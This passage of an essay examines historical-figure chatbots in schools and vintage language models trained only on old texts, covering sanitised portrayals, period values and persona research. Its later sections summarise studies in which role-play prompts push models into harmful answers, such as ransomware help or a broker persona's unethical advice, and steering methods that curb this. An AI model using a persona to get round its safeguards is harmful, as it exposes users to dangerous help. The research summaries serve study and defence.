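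By September 2026, Amy Allen and David Hicks, who study history education at Virginia Tech, had described the use of historical-figure chatbots as increasingly popular in social studies classrooms. In Civics of Technology's *From Technocuriosity to Chatty Geeps*, they tell teachers who are considering it, "please don't". They had found a Character.AI version of Anne Frank that gave the Holocaust's death toll and named J. K. Rowling, who was born twenty years after Anne Frank died, as a literary inspiration.

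*In Social Studies, Does AI Shortcut Historical Thinking?* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that National History Day, a contest in which American students research a topic and present a project, had banned AI. Under the contest's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for NHD Projects*, from 1 October 2026 students may not use generative AI for the research, analysis, design or creation of a project, and those who do risk disqualification.

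The contest used to let students brainstorm topics and look for sources with generative AI, but the new rule forbids both. Students also can't use it to rewrite text or ask a companion chatbot for feedback. Spelling checkers, bibliography generators and ordinary search rankings are still allowed, and contest officials will decide case by case for students who have disabilities or are still learning English. Students who used AI for certain early steps before October will keep their place but must disclose it.

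National History Day's guidance doesn't mention historical-figure chatbots, and it doesn't govern ordinary lessons. A student who interviewed a simulated Frederick Douglass for her contest entry would presumably break the rule against using generative AI for research, but her teacher could still use the same bot in class. National History Day's main reason for the rule also applies to these chatbots. It says that even an accurate generative tool does the thinking for the student. A bot that explains how Douglass saw slavery does the part of the exercise that teachers of historical empathy want students to do themselves.

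### Four faults under one word

Critics use "sanitised" for several faults, and fixing one may not fix the others. A chatbot that portrays Himmler as repentant is unfaithful to the historical figure. It presents a man who was proud of mass murder as one who failed to stop it, and it implies that even the worst perpetrators agreed with us in the end. A more faithful model would correct this, as would a plain statement of what Himmler said at Posen.

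Portraying a victim as consoling does a different kind of harm. When the simulated Anne Frank told Schönemann not to focus on blame, it seemed to absolve her killers, which only the real Anne Frank had any standing to do. Her age and fame give the message an authority it wouldn't have coming from a textbook author. Students may also find it hard to argue with her, whereas they have reason to be suspicious of a repentant Himmler.

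A chatbot can get facts wrong without sanitising them. In *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust*, Berendsen describes a video in which an AI-generated Anne Frank says that the Nazis murdered her in Auschwitz. She died in Bergen-Belsen, most likely of typhus. The error doesn't make her death sound milder, but Holocaust deniers like to exploit such mistakes. The latest models score far higher than their predecessors on tests of period knowledge, so chatbots of famous figures should make fewer of these errors than they did in 2023. Errors about obscure people and places will probably persist longer. Makhortykh writes that when researchers asked Google's Bard about the 1941 massacres at Liubar in Ukraine, it filled the gaps with details from the better-known massacre at Babyn Yar. At other times it invented quotations from witnesses.

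Even a bot that gets every fact and attitude right still invents speech. If a future model wrote answers that every expert on Anne Frank thought she might have given, she still wouldn't have given them, and students would find it harder to tell her words from the model's. Common Sense Media's review *Khanmigo* calls the answers of Khan Academy's figures "speculations at best" and warns that they could shape children's ideas of those people despite frequent reminders that the conversation is simulated. The review adds that pupils come to Khan Academy because they trust its lessons, which makes them less likely to check the chatbot's answers.

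### Should schools use these voices at all?

The critics of Historical Figures wanted incompatible things. Some complained that Himmler sounded sorry, in effect asking for a more faithful portrayal. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called pretend conversations with Hitler "deeply disturbing" and wanted the developers to consider removing him and the other Nazis entirely. Making Hitler more convincing would have satisfied the first group but alarmed her even more.

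Those who want chatbots to portray historical figures faithfully can argue that making perpetrators sound remorseful falsifies the most important part of the history. Many perpetrators thought they were doing right, and a student who meets only remorseful ones may conclude that people commit atrocities against their own better judgement. That student would be poorly prepared for a movement whose members are sure they are right, just as one who had met only regretful planters would be poorly prepared for George Fitzhugh, who defended slavery as good for the enslaved.

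This argument supports teaching perpetrators' real views more strongly than it supports letting students chat with simulated perpetrators. A teacher who hands out a page of Himmler's Posen speech knows everything students will read on it. Nobody has read a chatbot's replies in advance, and it can adapt its case to each student's objections for as long as the student keeps typing. Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, asked whether neo-Nazis would come to the app for a dialogue with Hitler. Anyone can also post a screenshot of an accurate Hitler chatbot's replies without the lesson that accompanied them.

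Allen and Hicks would prefer no impersonation at all. They describe a synthetic voice as a palimpsest, a page written over many times, because it layers existing accounts and cultural memories. It may show how people have represented Anne Frank, but not what she would have said. They therefore suggest treating a transcript as an artefact of the present. A class could compare the consoling bot with the diary and ask why later generations have preferred the hopeful passages. This exercise uses the chatbot's unfaithfulness as teaching material and requires students to read the diary.

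Jared Ten Brink, a doctoral student in education and a member of the Nottawaseppi Huron Band of the Potawatomi, wants high-school students to read primary sources without "the filter of a chatbot". He was discussing a film that lets viewers question an animated version of Sacagawea, the young Shoshone woman who helped to guide the Lewis and Clark expedition. Lynn Rogoff, who made the film, defends it in *Should Students Chat With AI Versions of Historical Figures?* (Young, 2024). She says that the expedition's journals are hard to read, and that students are more likely to want to read them once their imagination has been caught.

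Rogoff's argument is worth taking seriously, because students learn nothing from a source they don't read. But it depends on students moving on to the journals, and a chatbot that answers every question gives them less reason to. Sacagawea is also a difficult choice because she left no writings, so a bot has to build her opinions largely from the journals of the men she travelled with and from later interpretations of her. Ten Brink's alternative also relies on those men's accounts, but a student who reads the journals can see who wrote them.

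A compromise is to voice some figures, with notes and a teacher present, and refuse others. SchoolAI argues for something like this when it says it trusts teachers to lead complex discussions and make sure students understand they are watching a role-play. Deciding whom to refuse is difficult. The instructions for SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot* limit it to "deceased, historically significant individuals", which protects the living but admits both Himmler and Anne Frank. A rule against perpetrators would raise the question of whether Jefferson counts as one. If a school excluded victims of atrocity out of respect but kept presidents and generals, students would hear mostly from people who had power.

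Rabbi Cooper's related objection was that the app offered Simon Wiesenthal, who survived the Holocaust and spent 50 years hunting Nazi war criminals, "in the same lineup" as the people he had hunted. This objection would apply even if every portrayal were perfectly accurate, because it concerns which figures the app offers together.

Allen and Hicks have the better argument about named victims of atrocity, especially when the victim left a book that a 13-year-old can read. Their argument is weaker for people whom no single individual represents. Hannes, the shoe-seller's son in the German history test, was invented, so a student who misjudges him doesn't harm a real person's memory. An invented planter based on many real letters could let students question an outlook without attributing invented words to a real person, though he could still misrepresent planters as a group.

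### Descendants and pupils

The dead can't object to what a chatbot makes them say, and their families usually have little power to object for them. Chadda said he had received one request to remove a figure, from Apple, which told him to take out its co-founder Steve Jobs or risk losing his place in the App Store. The families of Holocaust victims don't have that kind of power. Makhortykh writes that even before the AI boom they struggled to control what people could find out about their relatives online, and that survivors often consented to specific uses of their testimony long before these systems existed. He recommends that developers involve survivors, their descendants, Jewish communities, educators and historians throughout the design process.

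Some projects avoid invented speech by using recorded answers. *Dimensions in Testimony*, from the USC Shoah Foundation, lets visitors put questions to a Holocaust survivor on a screen, and the software chooses the most suitable reply from interviews the survivor recorded in advance. *Tell me, Inge*, launched in 2023, works similarly, and the survivor Inge Auerbacher and her relatives took part in making it. The software might choose a reply that doesn't fit the question, but it can't make her say anything she didn't say. Such projects have the speaker's consent, but they are possible only for people who were alive to record the answers, which rules out anyone from the 1850s.

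A chatbot can also answer questions about a historical figure without pretending to be that person. The Anne Frank House took this approach with Facebook years before the current chatbots. Their bot gave information about Anne Frank's life and about visiting the museum, according to JTA's *Anne Frank House, Facebook Partner On Chat-Bot With Teenage Diarist*.

A faithful voice also affects pupils unequally. If a Black pupil asks a simulated planter whether he would enslave her, a faithful answer would be abuse aimed at her, which her white classmates would only witness. A softened answer would spare her the insult but play down what was done to people like her. Reading a printed extract from Fitzhugh as a class would give her the same information without addressing her personally.

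Makhortykh advises teachers to consider how pupils' identities and backgrounds affect their response to such lessons, and to watch for stereotypes. He also quotes the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, whose 2019 recommendations warn against exercises that ask learners to imagine themselves directly involved in the Holocaust. The Alliance warns that some pupils may become excited by the power and even the "glamour" of the Nazis, and that those with traumatic family histories may experience intense stress. Pupils who question a chatbot aren't playing a role, as they are in the exercises the Alliance describes, but its concern about the appeal of Nazi power also applies to a charismatic simulated Hitler.

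UNESCO's guidance does not ban all conversations with simulated people. Makhortykh thinks interactive testimony can help pupils ask their own questions, provided teachers first explain the history and how the software works. He rejects virtual-reality simulations of concentration camps outright and urges extreme caution about using generative AI to write lesson materials on the Holocaust.

Another question is who decides how a group's past sounds. In a PBS piece about AI-generated text in general, Jean Darnell, a Black school librarian, argued that "Black folks must tell our own story to get it right" (Darnell, 2023). Her point would apply to a Tubman bot made without Black historians. Taken strictly, though, it is little help in deciding how a planter should sound, since no one would leave the portrayal of slavery to the planters' descendants.

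### What do students learn from them?

Most of the evidence about these chatbots comes from journalists and historians who went looking for faults, often in a single conversation. Their reports show that faults occur, but not how often students meet them. The evidence in favour is no stronger. SchoolAI says history teachers told it that students love the interaction and that the figures are "mostly accurate", but it gathered these customers' impressions after a public embarrassment and doesn't say how many teachers it asked. Brown's account of her wax museum describes one enthusiastic teacher's experience.

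Published classroom trials can be very small. In February 2024, twelve master's students of German at the University of Turin chatted in groups of three with simulated opponents and victims of the Nazi regime, including Anne Frank and Sophie Scholl, a student whom the Nazis executed for distributing leaflets. Researchers can use such a trial to find problems that come up in a lesson, but not to determine how much a class of 14-year-olds would learn or believe. Makhortykh says there is limited evidence that virtual and augmented reality, which museums often combine with AI, improve learning.

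Defenders of these products rely heavily on the teacher to correct mistakes. In a June 2023 survey that Bidarian cites, 87 per cent of American teachers, principals and district leaders said they had received no professional training in using AI in their work. The survey didn't measure how well they supervised chatbots, and many schools have probably trained staff since then. Pupils have also found unplanned uses for the chatbots. According to AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, some tried to get Khanmigo's Pythagoras to do their maths homework.

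A simple experiment could test what students learn from an Anne Frank chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign several classes to spend half an hour with either the chatbot or extracts from her diary. A week later, every student would answer questions about who was responsible for her death and how she thought of the people persecuting her. They would also sort a list of sentences into those she wrote and those she didn't, with some of the chatbot's lines mixed in. Researchers could measure enjoyment separately, because students might prefer the chatbot and still mistake its sentences for hers.

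## Does a model trained only on old texts hold the values of its period?

No instruction can remove what a modern model has learned about how events turned out. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. Developers have also trained modern models towards present-day norms, which is probably one reason that simulated planters sound apologetic. Some researchers therefore train period-only models from scratch on texts written before a chosen date. According to *TimeCapsule* (2026), a modern model playing a Victorian has to avoid mentioning aeroplanes, while a model trained only on nineteenth-century texts has never learned about them.

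Many of these projects are not mainly about values. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes training a model on texts up to 1600 to see whether it could arrive at ideas such as Newton's laws. That only requires the model not to know what came later, but representing a period's values requires more. Some students in the Hannes test assumed that a German voter in 1930 knew what the Nazis would later do. A model whose texts stop in 1929 can't make that mistake, but it could still misjudge the voter's politics.

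### Keeping 1913 in and later years out

TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released in June 2026 and describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, is the most careful attempt to keep later material out. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on about 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of the tokens come from digitised books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The researchers removed library stamps, web addresses and other traces of modern handling, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone.

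Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on sample answers from people or modern chatbots, which would bring in modern language and opinions. Luo and colleagues instead built each answer from a passage written before 1913 and applied a strict rule to its wording. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "thou" and auxiliary verbs, an answer passes only if

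every word in the answer ∈ V(p) ∪ A.

The rule keeps out a phrase like "gender equality", but it restricts only words, so an answer can still contradict its source. If a passage from 1880 argues that women are unfit to vote, the answer "Women should vote" would pass, because the passage supplies "women" and "vote", and the rule allows auxiliary verbs like "should". Such reversals are probably rare, since the answers come directly from the sources.

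Modern taste could also enter through the selection of answers. A language model ranked the candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense on their own, and the researchers kept the top 1,000. A modern model might well rank a calm passage about botany above an angry one about race, although nobody has tested whether this one did. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and people checked the questions for anachronisms. The researchers also made a larger set of 287,860 examples, for which a version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions.

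To find out whether later knowledge had leaked in, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia, covering 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each description was to the model, in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes.

A text scores 1 if each byte is on average as hard to predict as a coin toss, and higher scores mean the text is harder to predict. The basic version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 on texts about events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on texts about later events, while a modern model's scores varied little across the centuries.

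They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on the larger set added something correct to the description for 20.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.6 per cent of those after it. The low figure for later events is reassuring, but the figure for earlier events shows that the model often fails to recall things its texts probably cover, so it may have absorbed more later material than it can produce on request.

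The researchers traced some leaks to long-running serials catalogued under the year they began. One early version of the model could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that started in 1789. Its answer also included the claim that the Act had "expanded freedom of choice", a modern judgement that the test would have missed even though it would have caught the modern fact. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss leaked social values, because detecting them would require eliciting particular answers and judging them.

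### Learning conversation from a modern model

Talkie-1930 is larger, and its makers relied more on modern models to teach it to converse. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, which was then the cutoff for works out of copyright in the United States. They first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides.

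Next, they gave Talkie preference training on its own answers to a range of requests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

Any of these steps could unintentionally bring back present-day values. For example, Talkie might write two answers to a question about whether a wife should obey her husband, one saying yes and quoting scripture, the other saying that a sensible couple will talk things over. The judge is supposed to consider only how well each answer follows the request, but if it rates the second answer as more helpful, training will push Talkie a little towards a modern view of marriage. Small preferences like this could add up over thousands of comparisons.

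Levine and colleagues admit that conversational training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their evidence concerns style, as an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like a modern website after the training. Results from Underwood and colleagues indicate that the training also affected content, though they don't show that Talkie's values became more modern. On their probability test, the basic version favoured a right answer to 44.0 per cent of the knowledge and inference questions, and the conversational version to 25.1 per cent.

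Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models from Zurich, named after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past as it actually was. daily.dev lists five cutoff dates, so a researcher could ask the 1929 and 1933 versions the same question and compare their answers. According to Göttlich and colleagues, both the initial training and the fine-tuning use only texts from before each model's cutoff.

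| | TypewriterLM | Talkie-1930 | Ranke-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.24 billion | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Training text | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 80 billion tokens |
| Texts end in | 1913 | 1930 | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Could add to descriptions of events before the cutoff | 20.3% | 53.3% | Not in the test |
| Could add to descriptions of events after the cutoff | 0.6% | 0.9% | Not in the test |

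### Racist and sexist answers

Levine and colleagues warn that their model Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can produce offensive answers. Luo and colleagues say much the same about their model TypewriterLM and promise safety warnings and guardrails in future releases.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) report that when Talkie was asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it refused and said that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. It also called women intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues object that a casual user could take such answers for what everyone believed in 1930. W. E. B. Du Bois, a former professor, was among the many people then arguing against segregation in print.

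After releasing Talkie, its makers added a second model that flags answers as "potentially inappropriate" and hides them behind a button marked "Show it anyway". This is better for historical accuracy than the Historical Figures app's filter, which discarded hateful replies. But Polay and colleagues point out that this label warns about the wrong thing. They would rather tell users that the answer gives a narrow and incomplete view of the past.

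According to Polay and colleagues, Talkie's makers said that training the model to avoid bigoted answers would bias it. The critics reply that the choice of texts had already biased it. Training Talkie to be polite about race would spoil it as evidence of what people printed in 1930, but skipping that training doesn't make it a fair sample of what people thought then.

Access differs between the projects. Willison (2026) notes that both versions of Talkie carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, alter or sell them. The flagging protects only people who use the makers' website. TypewriterLM is also free to download. The Zurich team plans to publish its models under a "responsible access framework" for sensitive content, according to daily.dev, which doesn't explain who would qualify.

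### One model, many voices

Talkie's training texts end in 1930, but its answers don't consistently reflect that year. The historian Benjamin Breen tested the model before its release and asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860 (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Res Obscura, 2026). It sometimes named Herbert Hoover as president and sometimes James Buchanan, predicting that Lincoln would succeed Buchanan. Breen calls the model a "free-floating index" of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He found that the wording of a request could shift its answers towards the 1920s or back towards the eighteenth century.

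A model that drifts between 1860 and 1930 has no single period whose values it could hold, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn a period's values from it. Slavery, for example, was legal in fifteen American states in 1860, but by 1930 it had been illegal throughout the country for 65 years.

Fixing the date wouldn't be enough, because people alive in the same year disagreed. A simple way to picture the model is as a mixture of voices:

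P(answer | question) = Σ P(voice | question) × P(answer | voice).

Suppose a model always answers as either a defender of slavery, who 95 per cent of the time calls it just, or an abolitionist, who does so 2 per cent of the time. If a neutrally worded question produces each speaker equally often, then in 48.5 per cent of its answers the model will call slavery just, though hardly anyone in 1860 was that undecided. If the question is phrased as a letter to a gentleman in Charleston and produces the defender nine times in ten, the figure rises to 85.7 per cent, although the model's weights haven't changed.

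What was printed also determines whose voices the model can draw on. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times for its age, profession and home, it mostly described itself as a man, often a London physician, journalist or gentleman. The Old Bailey records, in which servants and labourers give evidence, make up only 0.07 per cent of the tokens in TypewriterLM's texts. Conversational training narrows the range further. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals used in this training, one of them from 1859, made Talkie's manner more like that of a late Victorian parlour, even though the basic version contains information about the 1920s.

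The linguist Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that such models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. He separates claims about texts, claims about public discourse and claims about a whole population, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. Talkie's answer about the Black professor is some evidence that people printed such views. To say that the view dominated public debate, a historian would need to know which publications Talkie was trained on, and its makers haven't released them. To say that most Americans held it, she would need evidence about people who never published anything.

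To judge whether a modern chatbot has itself adopted a view it voices in a role, a tester can compare the planter's speech with the Assistant's advice. Talkie has no modern Assistant, so its ordinary answers are the only out-of-role behaviour to test. Nobody had given it a character when it answered the question about the professor, which is some evidence that it had adopted segregationist views. But it answered as though it had a child, so it was speaking as an imagined parent, and a differently worded question might have produced a more liberal parent. The basic version is even harder to classify because it has no usual speaker and will continue a sermon against slavery as readily as one in favour of it.

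The definition of adopting can still apply to particular values. If Talkie advised against hiring Black teachers no matter how the question was worded, it would have adopted that value for any practical purpose. If its advice changed with the wording, it would be more accurately described as able to depict several outlooks without having adopted any of them.

### Has anyone measured these models' values?

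An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), came closer to measuring changing values than the makers of these models have. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They wanted to test whether methods for giving AI systems human values could follow moral change over time, so that future systems would not lock in the values of their own day. They summarised each model's answers to moral questions as a set of numbers so they could compare the centuries.

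However, those models had also learned from the modern web, because Qiu and colleagues made them by training versions of Llama 3 further on the old texts. If the thirteenth-century model gave a tolerant answer about heretics, the tolerance might have come from a medieval author or from Llama 3's original training data.

No one seems to have published a direct measurement of moral attitudes in TypewriterLM, Talkie or Ranke-4B. Göttlich and colleagues claim that models like theirs reproduce a period's "normative judgments" more reliably than prompted modern ones, but they give no figures in their essay. Polay and colleagues show a few striking answers from Talkie, but we can't tell from these how often it gives such answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports an experiment with a 1930 model, but the experiment measured how talking to the model affected people's beliefs about the past.

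Talkie would be a good model to start with because its makers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. Researchers could ask the twin and both versions of Talkie, basic and conversational, the same moral questions, each worded in a dozen ways. Comparing the twin with the basic version would show what the old texts contributed, and comparing the two versions of Talkie would show what the conversational training changed. To check whether the answers fit 1930, the researchers would also need letters and speeches from that year that were not in Talkie's training data, including some by people who were rarely published.

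## When does playing a character change how the model behaves outside the role?

Talkie has no modern Assistant to return to after speaking as a segregationist parent. Commercial chatbots have one, and most of their users probably assume that playing the planter stops affecting the chatbot's behavior once the conversation moves on. Whether it does stop depends partly on what was playing the character.

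### Two accounts of the performer

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor who improvises without a script. The model starts with a range of possible characters rather than a single one, and as the conversation goes on, it narrows the range to those who could have said everything so far. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a human player picks an object at the start. A chatbot may claim to have picked one, but it hasn't, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

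On this view, playing the planter can't influence the performer behind the role, because there isn't one. His speeches only make characters who might have given them more likely, and only while the speeches remain in the conversation.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues agrees with most of this, but treats the Assistant as a character that training has selected and refined. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

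P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the formula shows what the account predicts. Suppose an Assistant who shares the planter's values starts out a thousand times less probable than the ordinary one. If the planter's speeches appear in the training data as answers to ordinary questions, each speech might be ten times more probable from that Assistant than from the ordinary one, so three speeches would make the two Assistants equally probable. If every speech instead follows a request to play a planter, the ordinary Assistant is about as likely to give it, so even thousands of speeches change little.

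On both accounts, therefore, fine-tuning can have a lasting effect but a prompt alone can't. The persona selection model also predicts that a change will spread to other behaviour that fits the same recognisable character. The role-play view is compatible with that prediction but doesn't require it.

Making the Assistant the default does not remove the other characters. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove five personas, including an impolite one and an evil one, from each of six models. One standard method made a small Llama model less able to reproduce its own earlier rude answers, but it was still rude in new ways. On a scale where 100 means the persona has gone, its score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. Another method scored 73.7, but the quality of the model's answers fell to 1.1 out of 100. Li and colleagues developed a method that did better, though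 it moderately reduced the models' other abilities. A developer probably couldn't remove a planter character just by deleting its remembered lines, either.

### How far is a model from the Assistant?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure from the inside how far a model has moved from its default persona. When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, ranging from consultants and lawyers to ghosts and demons. For each role they combined five instructions with 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, averaged the activations for the rest, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

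axis = average for the Assistant − average for the roles.

The position of any later answer is how far its activations point in this direction.

The axis could have been an arbitrary line through the data, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. In all three models, that direction lay close to the axis, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and figures such as bards and ghosts towards the other. They also found that pushing models not yet trained as an Assistant towards the Assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection model well, because it suggests that developers make the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters the model had already learned.

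To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations with emotionally troubled users, and philosophical ones about whether the model was conscious, moved them well away from it. Some messages in the writing conversations also did this, including requests to write in a particular authorial voice. A request for a Victorian editor's opinion of a novel would probably do the same.

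Where the model's next answer falls seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, though users' messages also depend on how the conversation has gone. The content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one case, a model called Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about trading, and Qwen's answers moved back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused about half the time, although nobody had told it to stop playing the broker.

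Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in a role and then asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models further from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance from the Assistant doesn't measure how bad a role's values are. The angel and the demon were about equally far away, yet the demon was more harmful. An abolitionist preacher and a slaveholding one might also be about equally far away. The role instruction was still in the conversation when the harmful question came, so the test shows how a role carries over to a new topic, but not what remains after the role ends.

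The researchers then limited the movement with a technique they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the rule adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant. If the model is at 7, it does nothing. Applied to several adjacent layers, the cap reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round the model's rules by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of general ability.

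The cap might sanitise historical voices. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues simply pushed models towards the Assistant end. Before the push, Llama, playing an author who advocates the subjugation of women, proposed laws giving husbands authority over their wives. Afterwards, in the same role, it recommended addressing biases and stereotypes. The second answer is much better advice but a less faithful portrayal of a patriarch. A developer who wanted both a safe Assistant and a faithful Victorian would probably have to lift the cap while the model played the Victorian. The three models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and none reasons before it answers, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

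### Drift out of the character, drift out of the Assistant

Researchers use "persona drift" for movements in opposite directions. When a model playing a planter becomes milder over an hour, it drifts out of its assigned character, which spoils the depiction. When a coding assistant starts to talk about its personal tastes, it drifts out of its default Assistant persona, though nobody gave it a character to play. This second kind of drift changes how the model behaves outside a role.

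Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, studied how models drift out of character. They told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In conversations without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 after 28 turns.

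Reminders slowed this decline but didn't stop it. After the second rating, when reminders could start to have an effect, repeating the whole description of the student slowed the decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. The decline slowed most, by 87 per cent, when another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first rating and wrote a specific correction. The researchers call this result exploratory because they didn't test the method's components separately.

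ADHD symptoms aren't values, and as a friendly chat about school goes on, a student has fewer occasions to show symptoms. But the result agrees with *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which tested seven models in long dialogues and found that they tended to return to their baseline behaviour as the persona faded. So the main risk over a long lesson seems to be that the model stops playing the planter and goes back to behaving as the Assistant.

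Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, looked for the opposite movement in real programming sessions. They copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then threw the copy away so that the question couldn't affect later measurements. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the Assistant's usual manner. The measure of drift is

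drift = score after meaningless filler − score after the real session,

with filler of the same length. In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences. After the session, it might answer "Python" and explain why.

The researchers had 23 models continue one long session and then studied 57 sessions with fewer models. In the first test, 17 of the 23 changed by at least 0.30 points. The change was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for it. A short exchange reminding the model what it is restored the usual manner in nearly every model, but repeating the instructions worked about as well. Among models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

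These figures are uncertain because the size of the measured effect depends on the judge. The main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions, but when the researchers used five judges, the judges disagreed even about the direction of the drift. The models in the first test were also continuing a session that Claude had produced, so they may have been copying Claude's manner. In any case, when a model says it likes Python, its tone has changed more than its values.

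### After the role is taken away

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, in which a model would play the planter for twenty turns, be told to stop, and then answer the farm owner's question about his seasonal workers. The closest work is *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), which began with an accident. A personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, suddenly started to refer to Paul as someone else. Its software had sent the instruction describing Paul only at the start of each session, so on later turns the model still had the whole conversation but not the instruction.

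Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault deliberately. When an automated check by the software came just before the user's message, all ten sessions went wrong, and in eight of them the model treated Paul as a third party. When a conversation with the user rich in Paul's personality came just before it, the model did this in none of 20 sessions. Putting the instruction back restored the role every time. A conversation rich in a character's personality can therefore keep the model in the role after the instruction is gone, and half an hour of talk with Aristotle would presumably have the same effect.

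A normal-sounding conversation was a poor guide to who was speaking. In some sessions, the model seemed to recover after the user contradicted it. But when the user then asked, "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of the 18 agents without the role instruction answered as Paul, and the other 17 called themselves Claude. All 17 agents that still had the instruction answered as Paul. This model therefore mostly returns to its default identity when the role instruction is removed, even if it keeps chatting much as Paul did. However, the experiment tested only one model, and Paul had no objectionable values to leave behind. A model could call itself Claude and still give advice influenced by the planter's speeches.

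An experiment modelled on studies of forced compliance in people suggests that opinions a model voices on request can carry over into its later answers. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about a topic in statistics. They then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked for its true view of him. Its ratings still shifted towards the position it had argued. In the larger of two studies, GPT-4o rated Putin 2.0 standard deviations higher when told to write in his favour than when it wrote the neutral essay. The difference was 2.7 standard deviations when the researchers said that the model could choose freely but that a favourable essay would be more useful.

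Students in the large 2024 replication shifted their opinions by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but comparing that figure with GPT-4o's exaggerates the model's shift. Repeated answers from one model vary much less than the opinions of thousands of students, so the same shift counts as more standard deviations. The offer of a choice affected GPT-4o but not the students, which is stranger. The model's training data must have contained many accounts of the classic experiments, in which choice matters, and it may have been reproducing that pattern. No one has tested this guess.

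Lehr and colleagues took the effect of choice as a sign of something that works like a human self. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues replied that irrelevant features of a prompt often have large effects on a model. They found that a favourable essay raised GPT-4o's ratings no matter who had written it. Lehr (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that his team had never claimed the model was sentient, and offered new data to support the original interpretation.

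On both accounts of the self, the essay affects answers that should be independent of it, so it hardly matters for a history lesson which account is right. If the critics are right, the user can't avoid the problem by pasting in a planter's letters instead of having the model write them. Telling the model to disregard what came before also seems to offer weak protection, at least with an older model like GPT-4o. Starting a new conversation is more reliable.

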